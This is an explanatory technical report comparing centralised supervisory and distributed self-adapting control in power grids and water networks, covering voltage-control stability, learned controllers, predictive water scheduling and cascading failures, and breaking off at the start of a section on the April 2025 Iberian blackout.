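# Distributed Self-Adapting Control and Centralised Supervisory Control in Power and Water Systems: Safety and Verification

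## What do centralised supervisory control and distributed self-adapting control mean?

Operators mostly run power grids and water networks from a control room, while the pumps, valves, transformers and switches are at remote sites spread over a large area, often with no staff. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects measurements from the sites, displays them to an operator and carries commands back. At each site, a small industrial computer called a field controller reads the sensors and drives the equipment. Engineers call field controllers programmable logic controllers (PLCs) or remote terminal units (RTUs), and the two now do much the same work.

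In centralised supervisory control, the control room makes the decisions for the whole network. In distributed self-adapting control, local controllers make the decisions and keep changing their own decision rules after installation. These two differences are independent. A utility can give decisions to local controllers with fixed rules, or keep one central controller that retunes itself every night. A difference in safety between centralised supervisory control and distributed self-adapting control therefore doesn't by itself show which change caused it.

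### From the sensor to the screen and back

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic unit of all such systems as a loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity. A controller compares the measurement with a set point, the value operators want, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction. SCADA supervises many of these loops.

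One example is controlling the voltage on a distribution feeder, the line that supplies a district from a substation. Voltage usually falls with distance from the substation as customers draw current, but solar panels along the line can raise it again. *An Overview of Issues Related to IEEE Std 1547-2018 Requirements* (Narang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2021) explains that US utilities normally have to deliver between 114 and 126 volts to a 120-volt household. One of the tools they use is the voltage regulator, a transformer whose ratio changes in small steps called taps.

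In one example, the control room chooses the set point of a voltage regulator halfway along the feeder, and a field controller beside the regulator makes every tap change. On a hot afternoon, the voltage at the regulator sags to 117 volts, against a set point of 120. The field controller receives this reading from a sensor and moves the tap up without any message leaving the site. A server in the control room polls the field controller (asks for its latest readings), and the new voltage appears on the operator's screen beside a reading of 113 volts from the far end of the feeder, which the regulator cannot measure. The operator, or an optimisation program in the control room, raises the regulator's set point to 122. The field controller receives the command over the same link, stores the new set point and moves the tap again.

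A water tank's level reaches the control room in a similar way, but more slowly. An ultrasonic sensor measures the distance down to the surface and sends the result as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. *Automation of Water Supply System*, a design manual from India's Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs, specifies this signal range throughout. In a tank ten metres deep, 12 milliamps means five metres of water. An empty tank gives 4 milliamps and a broken wire gives zero, so the controller can tell them apart. If engineers have set the PLC to start the pump at six metres and stop it at nine, a reading of five metres starts the pump. The control room receives the level and the pump's status at its next poll, and an operator who expects a dry week may send back a higher starting level.

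Tanks often stand on a hill some distance from the pumps that fill them, so even this "local" decision may depend on a radio link. Designers plan for the loss of that link, and a pump can fall back on the pressure at its own outlet or on a clock. The City of Seattle's list of signals for its water sites includes a flag for failed PLC communication as well as the tank level. ManufacturingTomorrow (2021), a trade publication, describes a utility with 32 tank and pump stations where the PLC automatically switches between running the pumps by schedule and by level, and sends a warning to the SCADA program when something malfunctions.

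### Layers and time scales

Water systems can be controlled more slowly than power grids mainly because they store more. A tank can supply its district for hours with the pumps off. MoHUA therefore treats pumping stations and reservoirs, unlike treatment plants, as equipment that needs no time-critical control. A power grid stores very little energy of its own, chiefly in the spinning mass of its generators. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a primer from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, compares that spinning mass to a small surge tank on a pump's outlet. Frequency, nominally 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America, corresponds to the water level in the tank. It falls when customers take more power than generators supply and rises when they take less.

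When a large generator fails, several mechanisms act in turn. Within the first seconds, the remaining machines slow down slightly and give up some of their stored energy. Their governors, which work rather like a car's cruise control, detect the lower frequency locally and raise output without an outside signal. This "primary" response stops the fall but does not return the frequency to 60 Hz. "Secondary" control does that. A program called automatic generation control uses frequency and power-flow readings from SCADA to calculate how far the area is out of balance, then sends corrections to selected generators. On most grids, SCADA polls its data points every two to six seconds. Over the following minutes and hours, "tertiary" control replaces the reserves that the emergency used up. This hierarchy was not designed all at once, and *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) calls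 it organically grown.

Protection is faster than any of these. A relay is a device that detects a fault, such as the surge of current when a tree touches a line, and signals a circuit breaker to open. *Thinking fast and slow* (2026), a framework for sorting power-system decisions, gives 16 to 32 milliseconds for a relay trip and assigns the decision to the relay. Central systems then restore supply around the damaged section, which takes a few minutes. The breaker's mechanics now limit the speed of protection more than computing does. According to a conference session from the IET (2022), the British engineering institution, relays got down to a few milliseconds as early as 1976, while breakers still need about 40 milliseconds.

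| Action | Typical time | Where the decision falls |
|---|---|---|
| Relay trips a breaker | Tens of milliseconds | At the device |
| Governor raises a generator's output | Seconds to a minute | At the generator |
| Solar inverter adjusts its effect on voltage | Seconds, up to a minute or so | At the inverter |
| Automatic generation control | Tens of seconds to ten minutes | Control-room software |
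| Operators reroute supply after a fault | Minutes | Control-room staff and software |
| Reserves, generation schedules, pump schedules | Ten minutes to hours | Control room |

The shortest polling interval in NERC's range is two seconds, more than sixty times as long as the slowest of those relay trips. If a control room had to approve each trip, the equipment would burn before the approval came. Existing systems therefore already make their fastest decisions locally. NIST notes that many field devices carry their own programming and can act without instructions from the centre. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) reproduces the usual model of these layers, which puts sensors and actuators at level 0, field controllers at level 1, SCADA at level 2 and business networks at levels 4 and 5.

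The dispute is therefore about secondary control, the middle of the table. *A multilayer, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* (2020) argues that secondary control should also run without a central controller, because a grid should maintain its frequency when communications fail. Under this proposal, only the choice of the cheapest energy source would remain in a separate management layer.

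### Where the decision is made

*Decentralized Control in Active Distribution Grids via Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Karagiannopoulos, Aristidou and colleagues, 2024) sorts control schemes into the three standard categories, based on the communication they need.

In **centralised control**, one controller receives the measurements and decides for the whole network. It can find the best overall combination of actions, but it needs sensors and links that distribution networks rarely have. In **decentralised control**, each controller acts on its own measurements and exchanges nothing with the others. Karagiannopoulos and colleagues call this the most common approach in distribution networks today, because it is simple and cheap. Its weakness is that utilities tend to install the same settings everywhere, whatever the local conditions. In **distributed control**, local controllers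 decide for themselves but exchange data with neighbours. They can come close to the centralised optimum with little communication, but they are sensitive to delayed or corrupted messages. "Distributed" is also used loosely for any control without a centre.

Despite its name, the "distributed control system" that factories and treatment plants buy has centralised supervision. NIST describes a central supervisory loop that sends set points to controllers distributed around the plant.

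Whether control is centralised or distributed also depends on the scale considered. A grid control room is the centre for its substations, but the eastern and western grids of North America have no single centre for balancing. Each grid consists of many balancing authorities, organisations that match supply and demand within their own area. Neighbouring authorities read the same meters on the lines that connect them and follow agreed schedules of power exchange, and each corrects its own imbalance. Control is therefore distributed between control rooms, while reliability coordinators oversee the wider region.

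### Whether the rule changes

The other axis concerns the decision rule, which turns measurements into actions. A fixed rule stays the same after installation until a person replaces it. Engineers write most fixed rules, but a learned controller gets its rule from training, and an evolved controller gets its rule from repeated variation and selection in simulation. If either rule is frozen before deployment, it behaves as a fixed rule, though it may be hard to read. A self-adapting controller keeps changing its rule or its parameters while in service.

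Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a controller. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) describes it in the standard terms. At each step the controller observes a state *s*, such as voltages and loads, and takes an action *a*, such as changing an inverter's output. It then receives a reward *r*, a number that engineers define to be high for good operation. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, π. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward, J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Karagiannopoulos and colleagues' version, one neural network proposes actions and another estimates how much reward will follow from them. Random noise makes the controller try other actions, and some of these are bad, which is a strong reason to train in a simulator. Because the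 reward combines several goals, a policy may allow a few overvoltages in return for lower losses. "Safe" variants add a separate measure of violations and require it to stay below a threshold. The threshold may apply to the expected total, which allows occasional breaches, or to the expected value at each moment, which is stricter.

Evolutionary search is simpler. The engineer writes a candidate rule as a list of numbers, such as a pump's start and stop levels and the hours when cheap electricity justifies filling the tank early. A program generates a hundred lists at random, runs each through a simulated year and scores it, perhaps by energy cost plus a heavy penalty for every hour the tank is too low. It discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, mixes parts of good lists together and scores the new generation. After many rounds, the remaining rules score well on the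 simulated year. The method works even when nobody can write down how the score depends on the numbers, and it can evolve the structure of a small program as well as its settings. However, it can also favour rules that exploit flaws in the simulator, because these raise the score just as real improvements do.

Solar inverters already on the market show how a self-adapting rule differs from a fixed one. An inverter connects solar panels to the grid and can also absorb or supply reactive power, which delivers no net energy but shifts the voltage. Under the default "volt-VAR" rule, the inverter does neither when the voltage is between 117.6 and 122.4 volts on the 120-volt scale. Above that band it absorbs reactive power to lower the voltage, and below the band it supplies reactive power to raise it. IEEE 1547, the standard for these inverters, also requires them to be capable of a self-adjusting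 mode, in which the centre of the band moves towards the voltage the inverter has recently measured. Utilities choose whether to switch this mode on.

*Evaluation of Adaptive Volt-VAR to Mitigate PV Impacts* (Azzolini and Reno, 2022) compares a fixed and an adaptive rule for controlling an inverter's reactive power. In its example, an inverter measures 126 volts at noon, 3.6 above the edge of the band, and must absorb reactive power equal to 22 per cent of its rating. At half past twelve the voltage is still 126. The fixed rule would still require 22 per cent, but the adaptive rule, using a half-hour average, has moved the centre of the band from 120 to 123 volts and the edge from 122.4 to 125.4, so the inverter absorbs only 3.7 per cent. In simulations of a full year on a model of a real feeder, the fixed rule lost between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent of the solar energy to make room for reactive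 power. The adaptive rule lost less than 0.01 per cent, but it was much worse at bringing extreme voltages down, because an overvoltage that lasts long enough becomes the new reference. Both rules are decentralised, so these differences come entirely from adaptation.

The standard limits the drift. The reference has to stay within 5 per cent of nominal, or 114 to 126 volts, according to the grid simulator documentation from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute.

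North American grids also adapt a reference, to keep electric clocks accurate. Clocks that count the grid's cycles gain time when its frequency runs slightly high. In the eastern grid, once the clock error reaches ten seconds, a designated monitor can have every balancing authority aim for 59.98 hertz until the error falls below six seconds. This takes a little over three hours if the frequency stays at 59.98 hertz. In the western grid, each authority first makes small automatic corrections for its own past errors, and the monitor may also ask for a manual correction if the clock error grows too large. The table below puts these cases on the two axes.

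| | Rule stays fixed after installation | Rule or parameters keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Centralised** | Automatic generation control in Texas, where one authority balances the whole grid | Eastern grid's time monitor, which shifts the target frequency for every area |
| **Decentralised** | Inverter with the default volt-VAR rule; in simulation, the trained inverter controllers of Karagiannopoulos and colleagues | Inverter with a self-adjusting reference voltage |
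| **Distributed** | Neighbouring balancing authorities with shared meters and agreed exchange schedules | Western grid's authorities, each of which corrects for its own past errors |

A control engineer could fairly object that the devices in the right-hand column barely adapt. In each case, one number changes according to a fixed formula, so the controller arguably follows a fixed rule with a memory. The same objection applies in principle to a neural network that retrains itself every night, since its training procedure is also fixed. The difference is how much of the controller's behaviour depends on the part that changes. An engineer can list in advance everything the inverter might do when only one bounded number changes, but nobody can do this for a network with a hundred thousand changing weights. Arguments for and against self-adapting control mostly concern controllers with many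 changing parameters, and the devices in the right-hand column are weak evidence about such controllers.

Confusion between the axes is easy to find in practice. National Grid, a utility that has run decentralised volt-VAR control in Massachusetts for several years, is replacing it with a central system by late 2026. DISTRIBUTECH's *National Grid-Modernizing the Grid with Volt-VAR Optimization* (2026), the summary of a talk by the utility's engineers, lists three problems with the old scheme: hard-coded logic put voltage ahead of reactive power and caused needless tap changes, wrong settings made capacitors lock out across the network, and staff had to switch the scheme off by hand whenever they rearranged the feeders. The engineers present all three as reasons to centralise, but only the third has much to do with where decisions were made, since a central system can also have bad logic and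 wrong settings. The move also stays within the left-hand column, because the new optimiser recalculates from fresh data but does not rewrite its own method.

### Safety, security, reliability, and what counts as safer

Safety means that the system does not injure people or damage equipment or the environment. Security means that outsiders and disloyal insiders cannot read, alter or block its data and commands. Reliability means that customers get power and water, within the proper limits, when they want them. A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A relay that disconnects a healthy line can cut off a town without endangering anyone, and a water plant may run for years without interruption while an intruder has access to its SCADA network. A failure of one property can also cause a failure of another. For example, a forged tank level can make a pump overfill or drain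 the tank.

Whether one arrangement is safer than another depends on four measures, and they apply to faults and attacks alike:

- **Frequency of failure**: how often the network harms someone, damages equipment or fails to deliver.
- **Size of the worst failures**: how many people the rare, large events affect, and for how long.
- **Time to recover**: how long normal service takes to return. NIST treats speed of recovery as a major mark of a good security programme. It also recommends designs that step down in stages, from full automation to closer human involvement to manual operation.
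- **Ability to detect and correct**: whether anyone notices that a controller is misbehaving before it does damage, and can then put it right.

Averages do not show the second of these. A hundred local faults that each leave a hundred customers without power for an hour add up to 10,000 customer-hours, and so does a single fault that leaves 10,000 customers without power for an hour. When the faults are scattered, neighbours with electricity can help, and repair crews can take the faults in turn. A single large outage may also stop the pumps that supply the same district with water. Large failures are also harder to learn from because they are rare, and a few years without one are little evidence of what the next will be like.

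## How well can controllers run a network they see only in part?

A local controller on a feeder measures the voltage at its own site, but that voltage depends on every customer and inverter along the line. To work out what such a controller can achieve, engineers use a linear approximation of the feeder, which is close to the truth while voltages stay near nominal:

v = Xq + d

Here v lists how far the voltage at each site is from nominal, and q lists the reactive power that each inverter supplies, with a minus sign when it absorbs. The list d holds the deviations that customers' demand and solar output would cause if q were zero. The entry in row i and column j of the sensitivity matrix X is the change in voltage at site i for each unit of reactive power at site j. On a feeder without loops, this entry equals the reactance (the opposition to alternating current that comes from a line's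 magnetic field) of the stretch of line that both sites share on the way back to the substation. X is therefore symmetric, which means that any two sites affect each other equally. All quantities are "per unit", so a deviation of 0.05 means 5 per cent of nominal voltage.

The simplest local rule is droop control. Each inverter multiplies its own voltage deviation by a gain k and absorbs that much reactive power, so q = −kv. The default volt-VAR rule for solar inverters is a droop rule with a flat band in the middle and a cap at each end.

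### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Suppose one inverter is halfway along a feeder and another is at the far end, and each half of the line has a reactance of 0.1. The rows of X are then (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). At each step, each inverter measures its voltage and sets its output for the next step, which gives v(t+1) = −kXv(t) + d. Let e(t) be the difference between v(t) and the resting point, where the voltages stop changing. Subtracting the resting point from both sides removes d and leaves e(t+1) = −kXe(t).

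With a gain of 4.5 and only the first inverter in service, each step multiplies the error by −4.5 × 0.1 = −0.45. An error of 1 per cent becomes −0.45 per cent, then 0.2 per cent, and soon disappears. With only the far inverter in service, the factor is −0.9, so the voltage overshoots at every step but still settles. Either inverter would therefore pass a test on its own.

When both run, each also reacts to voltage changes that the other caused. The error is now a mixture of two patterns, the eigenvectors of X, which the matrix scales without changing their shape. The scaling factors are its eigenvalues. For this matrix they solve λ² − 0.3λ + 0.01 = 0, which gives 0.262 and 0.038. In the first pattern both voltages move in the same direction, the far one 1.6 times as much. Each step multiplies this pattern by −4.5 × 0.262 = −1.18, so it grows. In general every pattern shrinks only if

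k × λmax < 1,

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. For this feeder, the gain has to stay below about 3.8.

If sunshine alone would raise the two voltages by 1 and 2 per cent, the voltage at the far end of the line deviates from nominal by 2.0, −0.2, 2.4, −0.7 and 2.9 per cent in successive steps, and passes 6 per cent at the tenth. An equilibrium exists with both voltages within 1 per cent of nominal, but the controllers never reach it. In a real inverter, the limit on reactive power would stop the swings from growing, but the voltage would keep oscillating between bounds.

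The limit also falls as more inverters join. A single inverter at the far end would be stable up to a gain of 5. If ten customers there install inverters, every entry of their ten-by-ten matrix is 0.2, the largest eigenvalue is 2 and the joint limit is 0.5. A setting that was safe when an inverter was installed can therefore become unsafe when neighbours install the same product.

Under a gentler rule, called the incremental rule, an inverter adds a correction to its present output, so q(t+1) = q(t) − kv(t). The error factor for each pattern becomes 1 − kλ, and the gain can go up to 2/λmax, or 7.6 on the two-inverter feeder. This rule also removes the deviation completely if the inverters have enough capacity, whereas droop leaves some of it. Under both rules, the limit on the gain depends on λmax, which is a property of the whole feeder, so whoever chooses the gain has to know something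 about the network even though the inverters don't need to communicate during operation.

### What a local reading leaves out

Limits on voltage and inverter output create a difficulty besides stability. On the same feeder, suppose each inverter can supply or absorb at most 0.1, and both voltages must stay within 5 per cent of nominal. At noon, solar output would push the two sites 3 and 7.5 per cent above nominal. If the far inverter absorbs all it can, its own site is still 5.5 per cent above nominal. The first inverter must absorb at least 0.05 to bring the far site within the limit, and its own reading is then 1.5 per cent above nominal or lower.

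On another afternoon, a factory starts up at the far end and would pull that site 7.5 per cent below nominal, while solar panels near the first site would hold it 0.5 per cent above. The first inverter then has to supply at least 0.05, and its reading is 2 per cent or higher. Across the two afternoons, it must therefore absorb at the lower reading and supply at the higher one. Any rule that makes an inverter absorb more as its own voltage rises, as droop and volt-VAR rules do, fails in at least one of these cases. In the factory case, the first inverter reads a high voltage and absorbs, which lowers the far end further. Both cases can be solved by running both inverters at full output in the same direction, which leaves the far site 4.5 per cent from nominal.

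Bolognani, Carli, Cavraro and Zampieri showed in *On the Need for Communication for Voltage Regulation of Power Distribution Grids* (2019) that purely local rules can fail to bring voltages within limits even where a feasible solution exists. A little communication can be enough to fix this. Ortmann, Bolognani and colleagues found in *Fully Distributed Peer-to-Peer Optimal Voltage Control with Minimal Model Requirements* (2019) that short-range messages are enough if each controller also knows its electrical distance to its neighbours. They tested their controller on a real 400-volt feeder with messages that arrived out of step. In *Voltage Control Using Limited Communication* (2017), Magnússon, Qu and colleagues reduced the messages to a few bits between neighbours at each step and derived upper limits on the number of bits needed for a given accuracy.

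Controllers that work without a central controller can still need a lot of shared knowledge. *Decentralized Local Voltage Control for Active Distribution Networks* (Vieira Fernandes, Kar and Santos Silva, 2025) describes a scheme that is distributed in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. Each controller exchanges data only with its electrical neighbours, and no node supervises the others. But every controller keeps a running estimate of what all the controllable devices are doing, and uses a linear model of the network to predict the effect. The scheme improved voltages in simulations of a low-voltage test network.

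Finding the best rule for each controller is hard even in tiny problems. Hans Witsenhausen gave the standard example in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968). Two controllers act in turn on a single random number, which has a standard deviation of 5 in the usual test case. The first knows the number exactly and can change it, with a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the change. The second measures the result with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, then subtracts its best guess without penalty. The square of whatever remains is added to the total penalty. Linear rules are optimal in problems of this kind when there is one controller that remembers everything, but here the best linear rules give a total penalty of about 0.96, while Witsenhausen's alternative gives about 0.40. In his alternative, the first controller moves the number to +5 or −5, whichever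 has the same sign, in effect sending a message through the plant that the second can read almost without error.

Finding the best joint rule becomes harder as the problem grows. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that no algorithm can do this efficiently in every case once two controllers have different partial views, although an efficient algorithm exists for a single controller that observes the full state. These results concern worst cases, and a feeder has much more structure than those. The methods that follow depend on that structure, especially on the symmetry of X.

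### Building stability into a learned controller

A neural network can represent a more flexible rule than a straight line, but unrestricted training does nothing to prevent the oscillation in the two-inverter example. Shi, Qu, Low, Anandkumar and Wierman, in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (2022; longer version with Feng, 2024), gave each inverter a network whose only input is the local voltage. They restricted its weights so that the response is monotone, meaning that it moves in only one direction as the voltage rises. Reinforcement learning then shapes the curve within that restriction. Any weights that training can reach keep the response monotone, even in conditions that never came up in training. This avoids having to prove afterwards that a freely trained network is stable, which is harder.

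The restriction sometimes rules out the right action. In the factory case, an inverter should supply power although its own voltage is high. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, relaxed the condition so that the controllers have to be monotone only as a group. For any two sets of voltages, each controller's change in reactive power times the change in its own voltage gives a product, and the sum of these products must not be positive. Between the noon case and the factory case, with both inverters at full output, the first inverter contributes +0.003 and the far one −0.018. The total is −0.015, so the pair satisfies the new condition even though the first inverter breaks the old one.

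Yuan and colleagues guarantee this for a neural network by training one that can represent only convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the voltages. The downhill slope of a convex function always satisfies the group condition, so each controller's target output is the downhill slope with respect to its own voltage. Controllers that can all communicate with one another share one such function. A controller that belongs to several groups adds up the slopes, and a controller without links has its own function. The method therefore works with whatever communication links a utility has, even if they do not follow the power lines.

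The controllers also move only a fraction ε of the way to their target at each step. The voltages are guaranteed to settle if ε is below both 1 and 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²), where L is the steepest response of the controllers and ‖X‖ is the largest eigenvalue of X. As ε approaches 1, this becomes the droop condition again, which requires the gain times the largest eigenvalue to be below one. In the two-inverter example with a gain of 4.5, moving 83 per cent of the way at each step would stop the oscillation.

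Yuan and colleagues tested this on a model of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego, with 49 buses (connection points) and 13 controllable solar generators. They trained the controllers on 22 days of campus data to imitate the solutions of a central optimiser, then tested them on another day with random noise added. A combined daily measure of voltage deviations and losses was 2.38 with no control and 0.77 with local controllers. It fell to 0.76 and 0.72 with two partial communication networks, and to 0.70 with full exchange between the 13 controllers. The central optimum was 0.46. Local control achieved 84 per cent of the possible reduction, and full communication achieved 87 per cent.

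Communication may still be worth having, because a cost summed over one ordinary day barely reflects rare cases such as the noon and factory examples, where a local rule fails outright. Better links between the 13 generators would also leave part of the gap to the optimum, because the central optimiser used data from the buses without controllers and the group condition excludes some good rules along with the unstable ones.

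The proof covers the linear model and assumes that demand and solar output stay constant while the voltages settle. For the real network, which is nonlinear, it guarantees stability only near the resting point, and Yuan and colleagues do not establish how near. In their simulations, which used the nonlinear equations, 1 per cent noise in the voltage readings raised the costs by less than half a per cent.

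All these controllers learn before installation, from data on the whole network. Dong and Cui (2026) showed in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* that an inverter can also learn its gain in service, from its own voltage record alone. This is surprising because the objective covers the entire feeder, and each inverter's gain affects every site.

In the simplest case of their formula, an inverter compares its voltage deviation at one step with its deviation at the next. The gain should go up if the two have the same sign, because the correction was too weak, and down if the signs differ, because the correction overshot. Another term pulls the gain towards zero to save effort. Over longer periods, the inverter multiplies early readings by later ones in a fixed pattern and adds the products. Because X is symmetric, this sum is exactly the slope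 of the feeder-wide cost with respect to that inverter's gain, so the inverter can find the slope without a model of the network or messages from other inverters.

Dong and Cui simulated the method on a standard 33-bus feeder, using demand and solar data from a working distribution system in California. Over 30 days, the average daily cost was 0.614, compared with 1.035 with fixed gains, and voltages were outside the 5 per cent limits for 0.9 minutes a day, compared with 20.8. When load rose sharply after 3 p.m. one day, the learning inverters raised their gains and kept all voltages within limits, but with the fixed-gain inverters some voltages went outside them.

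The comparison uses only one set of fixed gains, and a better-chosen set would presumably have narrowed the difference. The exact result also holds only for one way of weighting the voltage deviations, and only while demand stays constant during each learning round. More importantly, an engineer has to set the range in which the gains may move, and the stability proof requires every combination of gains in that range to be stable. For equal gains under the incremental rule, this means keeping them below 2/λmax. The engineer therefore still needs knowledge of the network to set the bounds, though no longer to choose the gains themselves.

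### Local, coordinated and central control compared

A central controller has more information than local controllers but receives it later. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (Xie, Cui and Wierman, 2025) measures this trade-off by simulating a data centre's internal power network. The network has eight computing clusters with backup batteries, two large batteries and a cooling plant. One second into each run, a 100-megawatt generator on the outside grid fails. Without voltage control, the data centre disconnects itself 0.8 seconds later, and the grid voltage jumps to 10 per cent above nominal. The central controller solves an optimisation problem for all devices and acts 50 milliseconds late, while the local controllers apply the incremental rule every 5 milliseconds.

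| Control inside the data centre | Largest voltage deviation | Mean voltage deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.081 |
| Central | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Local | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Central, delay of 200 milliseconds | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Central, reactive power only | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Local, reactive power only | 0.125 | 0.034 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that local control is better once the central delay exceeds 10 milliseconds. Their figures support this for the mean but not for the worst moment, where the central controller did better until the delay was much longer. The worst moment probably matters more for equipment that disconnects when the voltage crosses a limit. The central controller also did better on both measures when the devices could adjust only reactive power, which left less spare capacity and made coordination more important. Both controllers kept the data centre connected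 in that case too. A delay of 200 milliseconds is short compared with a SCADA polling interval, so a control room would be at a larger disadvantage in an event this fast.

Learned controllers can have the same problem as those in the two-inverter example. Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, trained three battery controllers separately for an 18-bus low-voltage network. Each learned from its own smart meter data, in a local simulation that estimated the voltage to within about 2 per cent. Each controller reduced voltage violations when it ran alone, but when all three ran together, the batteries charged at the same time and pulled the voltage below the lower limit of 95 per cent. Each controller had learned to act strongly because no other battery was helping during its training.

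Liu and colleagues then let the controllers exchange their intended actions and voltage estimates with neighbours, and adjust their plans before acting. This was enough for three batteries, but for six the researchers also had to scale down every battery's actions and capacity. With three batteries, coordination worked only when the scaling factor was above about 0.5, because below that the batteries had too little power left to correct the voltage. With six, it worked only when the factor was below about 0.4. No single setting suited both networks, so a utility that added batteries one by one would have to retune the existing ones.

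On transmission grids, controllers must choose among many switch positions rather than choose a quantity. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by reconnecting lines within a substation, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the grid. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) divides this task between regional controllers, each of which proposes a change to its own part of the grid, and a coordinator that picks one proposal. The controllers act only when some line exceeds 95 per cent of its capacity. The score is how long the grid runs before a blackout, up to a week for a 5-bus grid and four weeks for a 14-bus grid. In the harder versions, a simulated opponent disconnects lines at random for four hours at a time.

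The regional controllers were either learned or "greedy". A greedy controller simulates every available action one step ahead and chooses the best. The main rule-based coordinator gives priority to the substation most at risk of overload. The table shows the average share of the period that each combination of regional controller and coordinator survived in test scenarios.

| Regional controllers | Coordinator | 5 buses, with outages | 14 buses, no outages | 14 buses, with outages |
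|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action at all | None | 9% | 19% | 4% |
| One learned controller for the whole grid | None | 100% | 84% | 6% |
| One greedy controller for the whole grid | None | 82% | 96% | 8% |
| Learned | Rule-based | 75% | 19% | Not run |
| Greedy | Rule-based | 100% | 85% | 7% |
| Learned | Learned | 98% | 93% | 14% |
| Greedy | Learned | 100% | 97% | 11% |

On the 5-bus grid without outages, every combination of coordinator and regional controllers that took any action survived the full week. De Mol and colleagues conclude that rule-based coordinators keep up only on this smallest grid, but the table supports a slightly narrower claim. On 14 buses, the rule-based coordinator did no better than taking no action when the regional controllers were learned, but it survived 85 per cent of the period when they were greedy, though the learned coordinator did better. De Mol and colleagues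 attribute the difference to planning, because a rule that always puts the most urgent overload first does not account for how a switching action affects what is possible later.

These are the best training runs of each type. With outages on 14 buses, de Mol and colleagues completed only two of ten runs for the greedy controllers with a learned coordinator. No arrangement was close to usable under those outages, and the best survived an average of about four days out of 28. Although the experiment divides decisions among regional controllers, each of them observes the whole grid.

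In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025) placed a controller on each power line, gave it a local view that a neural network builds from the grid's layout, and added a manager to coordinate the controllers. In the simulator that de Mol and colleagues used, this design consistently beat the field's standard baseline and needed much less computing than an expert system that simulates its options. This design also keeps a coordinator at the top, so the evidence from transmission grids supports dividing the work among controllers under a central coordinator, but there is little evidence on whether the coordinator can be removed.

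### Predictive control of drinking water

Water utilities face the same choice on a slower timescale. A predictive controller forecasts demand, typically for the next 24 hours, and uses a model of the tanks to find the cheapest schedule of pumps and valves that keeps every tank within limits. It carries out the first hour of the schedule, reads the tank levels and computes a new schedule. The model mostly consists of adding each tank's inflow over the next hour to its present volume and subtracting its outflow.

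A central version solves this for the whole city at once. Ocampo-Martinez, Barcelli, Puig and Bemporad compared it with a divided version in *Hierarchical and Decentralised Model Predictive Control of Drinking Water Networks* (2012), using a simplified model of Barcelona's network. They split the network into zones with as few connecting pipes as possible and gave each zone its own predictive controller. The controllers solve their problems in a set order. When one zone needs water from another, its controller sends the planned flow to the supplying zone's controller, which treats it as another customer demand. This report classes the divided version as distributed control because the controllers exchange plans. Its computation was easier to scale up, but it performed somewhat worse than the central version, a loss Ocampo-Martinez and colleagues judged acceptable.

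The loss arises because a zone's controller can request water at an hour when supplying it is expensive for the neighbouring zone, and a single pass through the zones leaves no chance to revise the request. Such a mistake rarely threatens supply by itself. If a zone receives 50 cubic metres an hour less than it planned, a tank with a reserve of 500 cubic metres covers the difference for ten hours, and the controllers will have replanned about ten times by then. A central controller also loses little by waiting a few seconds for its data. The case for dividing control of a water network therefore has to rest on the size of the computation, or on what happens when the central controller or its communication links fail.

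## Do distributed controllers contain cascading failures or spread them?

Suppose three identical lines carry 240 megawatts (MW) into a city, 80 MW each, and each line can safely carry 100 MW. A tree falls on one line, and its relay disconnects (trips) it. The other two now carry 120 MW each. If nobody acts, one of them overheats and trips some minutes later. The last line then carries all 240 MW, and its relay disconnects it almost at once. The whole city loses power even though every relay worked as intended. Engineers call this sequence a cascade.

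Cutting demand by 40 MW would stop the cascade, since the two lines can carry 200 MW between them. A local controller that measures one of the lines detects an overload of 20 MW. Because the lines share any reduction equally, the controller has to cut 40 MW of demand to take 20 MW off its own line. A second controller, on the other line, calculates the same cut at the same moment, so together they cut 80 MW, twice as much as necessary.

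The two controllers could agree beforehand to cut 20 MW each, but if one is out of order, the lines still carry 110 MW each and the cascade continues. They could also cut 10 MW each, measure again and repeat. This brings the total down to 200 MW in two steps without any messages, as long as the lines can withstand the overload until then. A central controller can order a cut of exactly 40 MW if it knows the line has tripped.

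### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

In that example, cutting too much demand is wasteful but safe, but it can be dangerous when the problem is high voltage. Long transmission lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and their net production is higher when they carry little current. On a sunny day with light flows, generators have to absorb the surplus. If the voltage gets too high and a generator disconnects to protect itself, it stops absorbing reactive power and the voltage rises further, which may disconnect the next generator.

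A blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. A second panel has since found that overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

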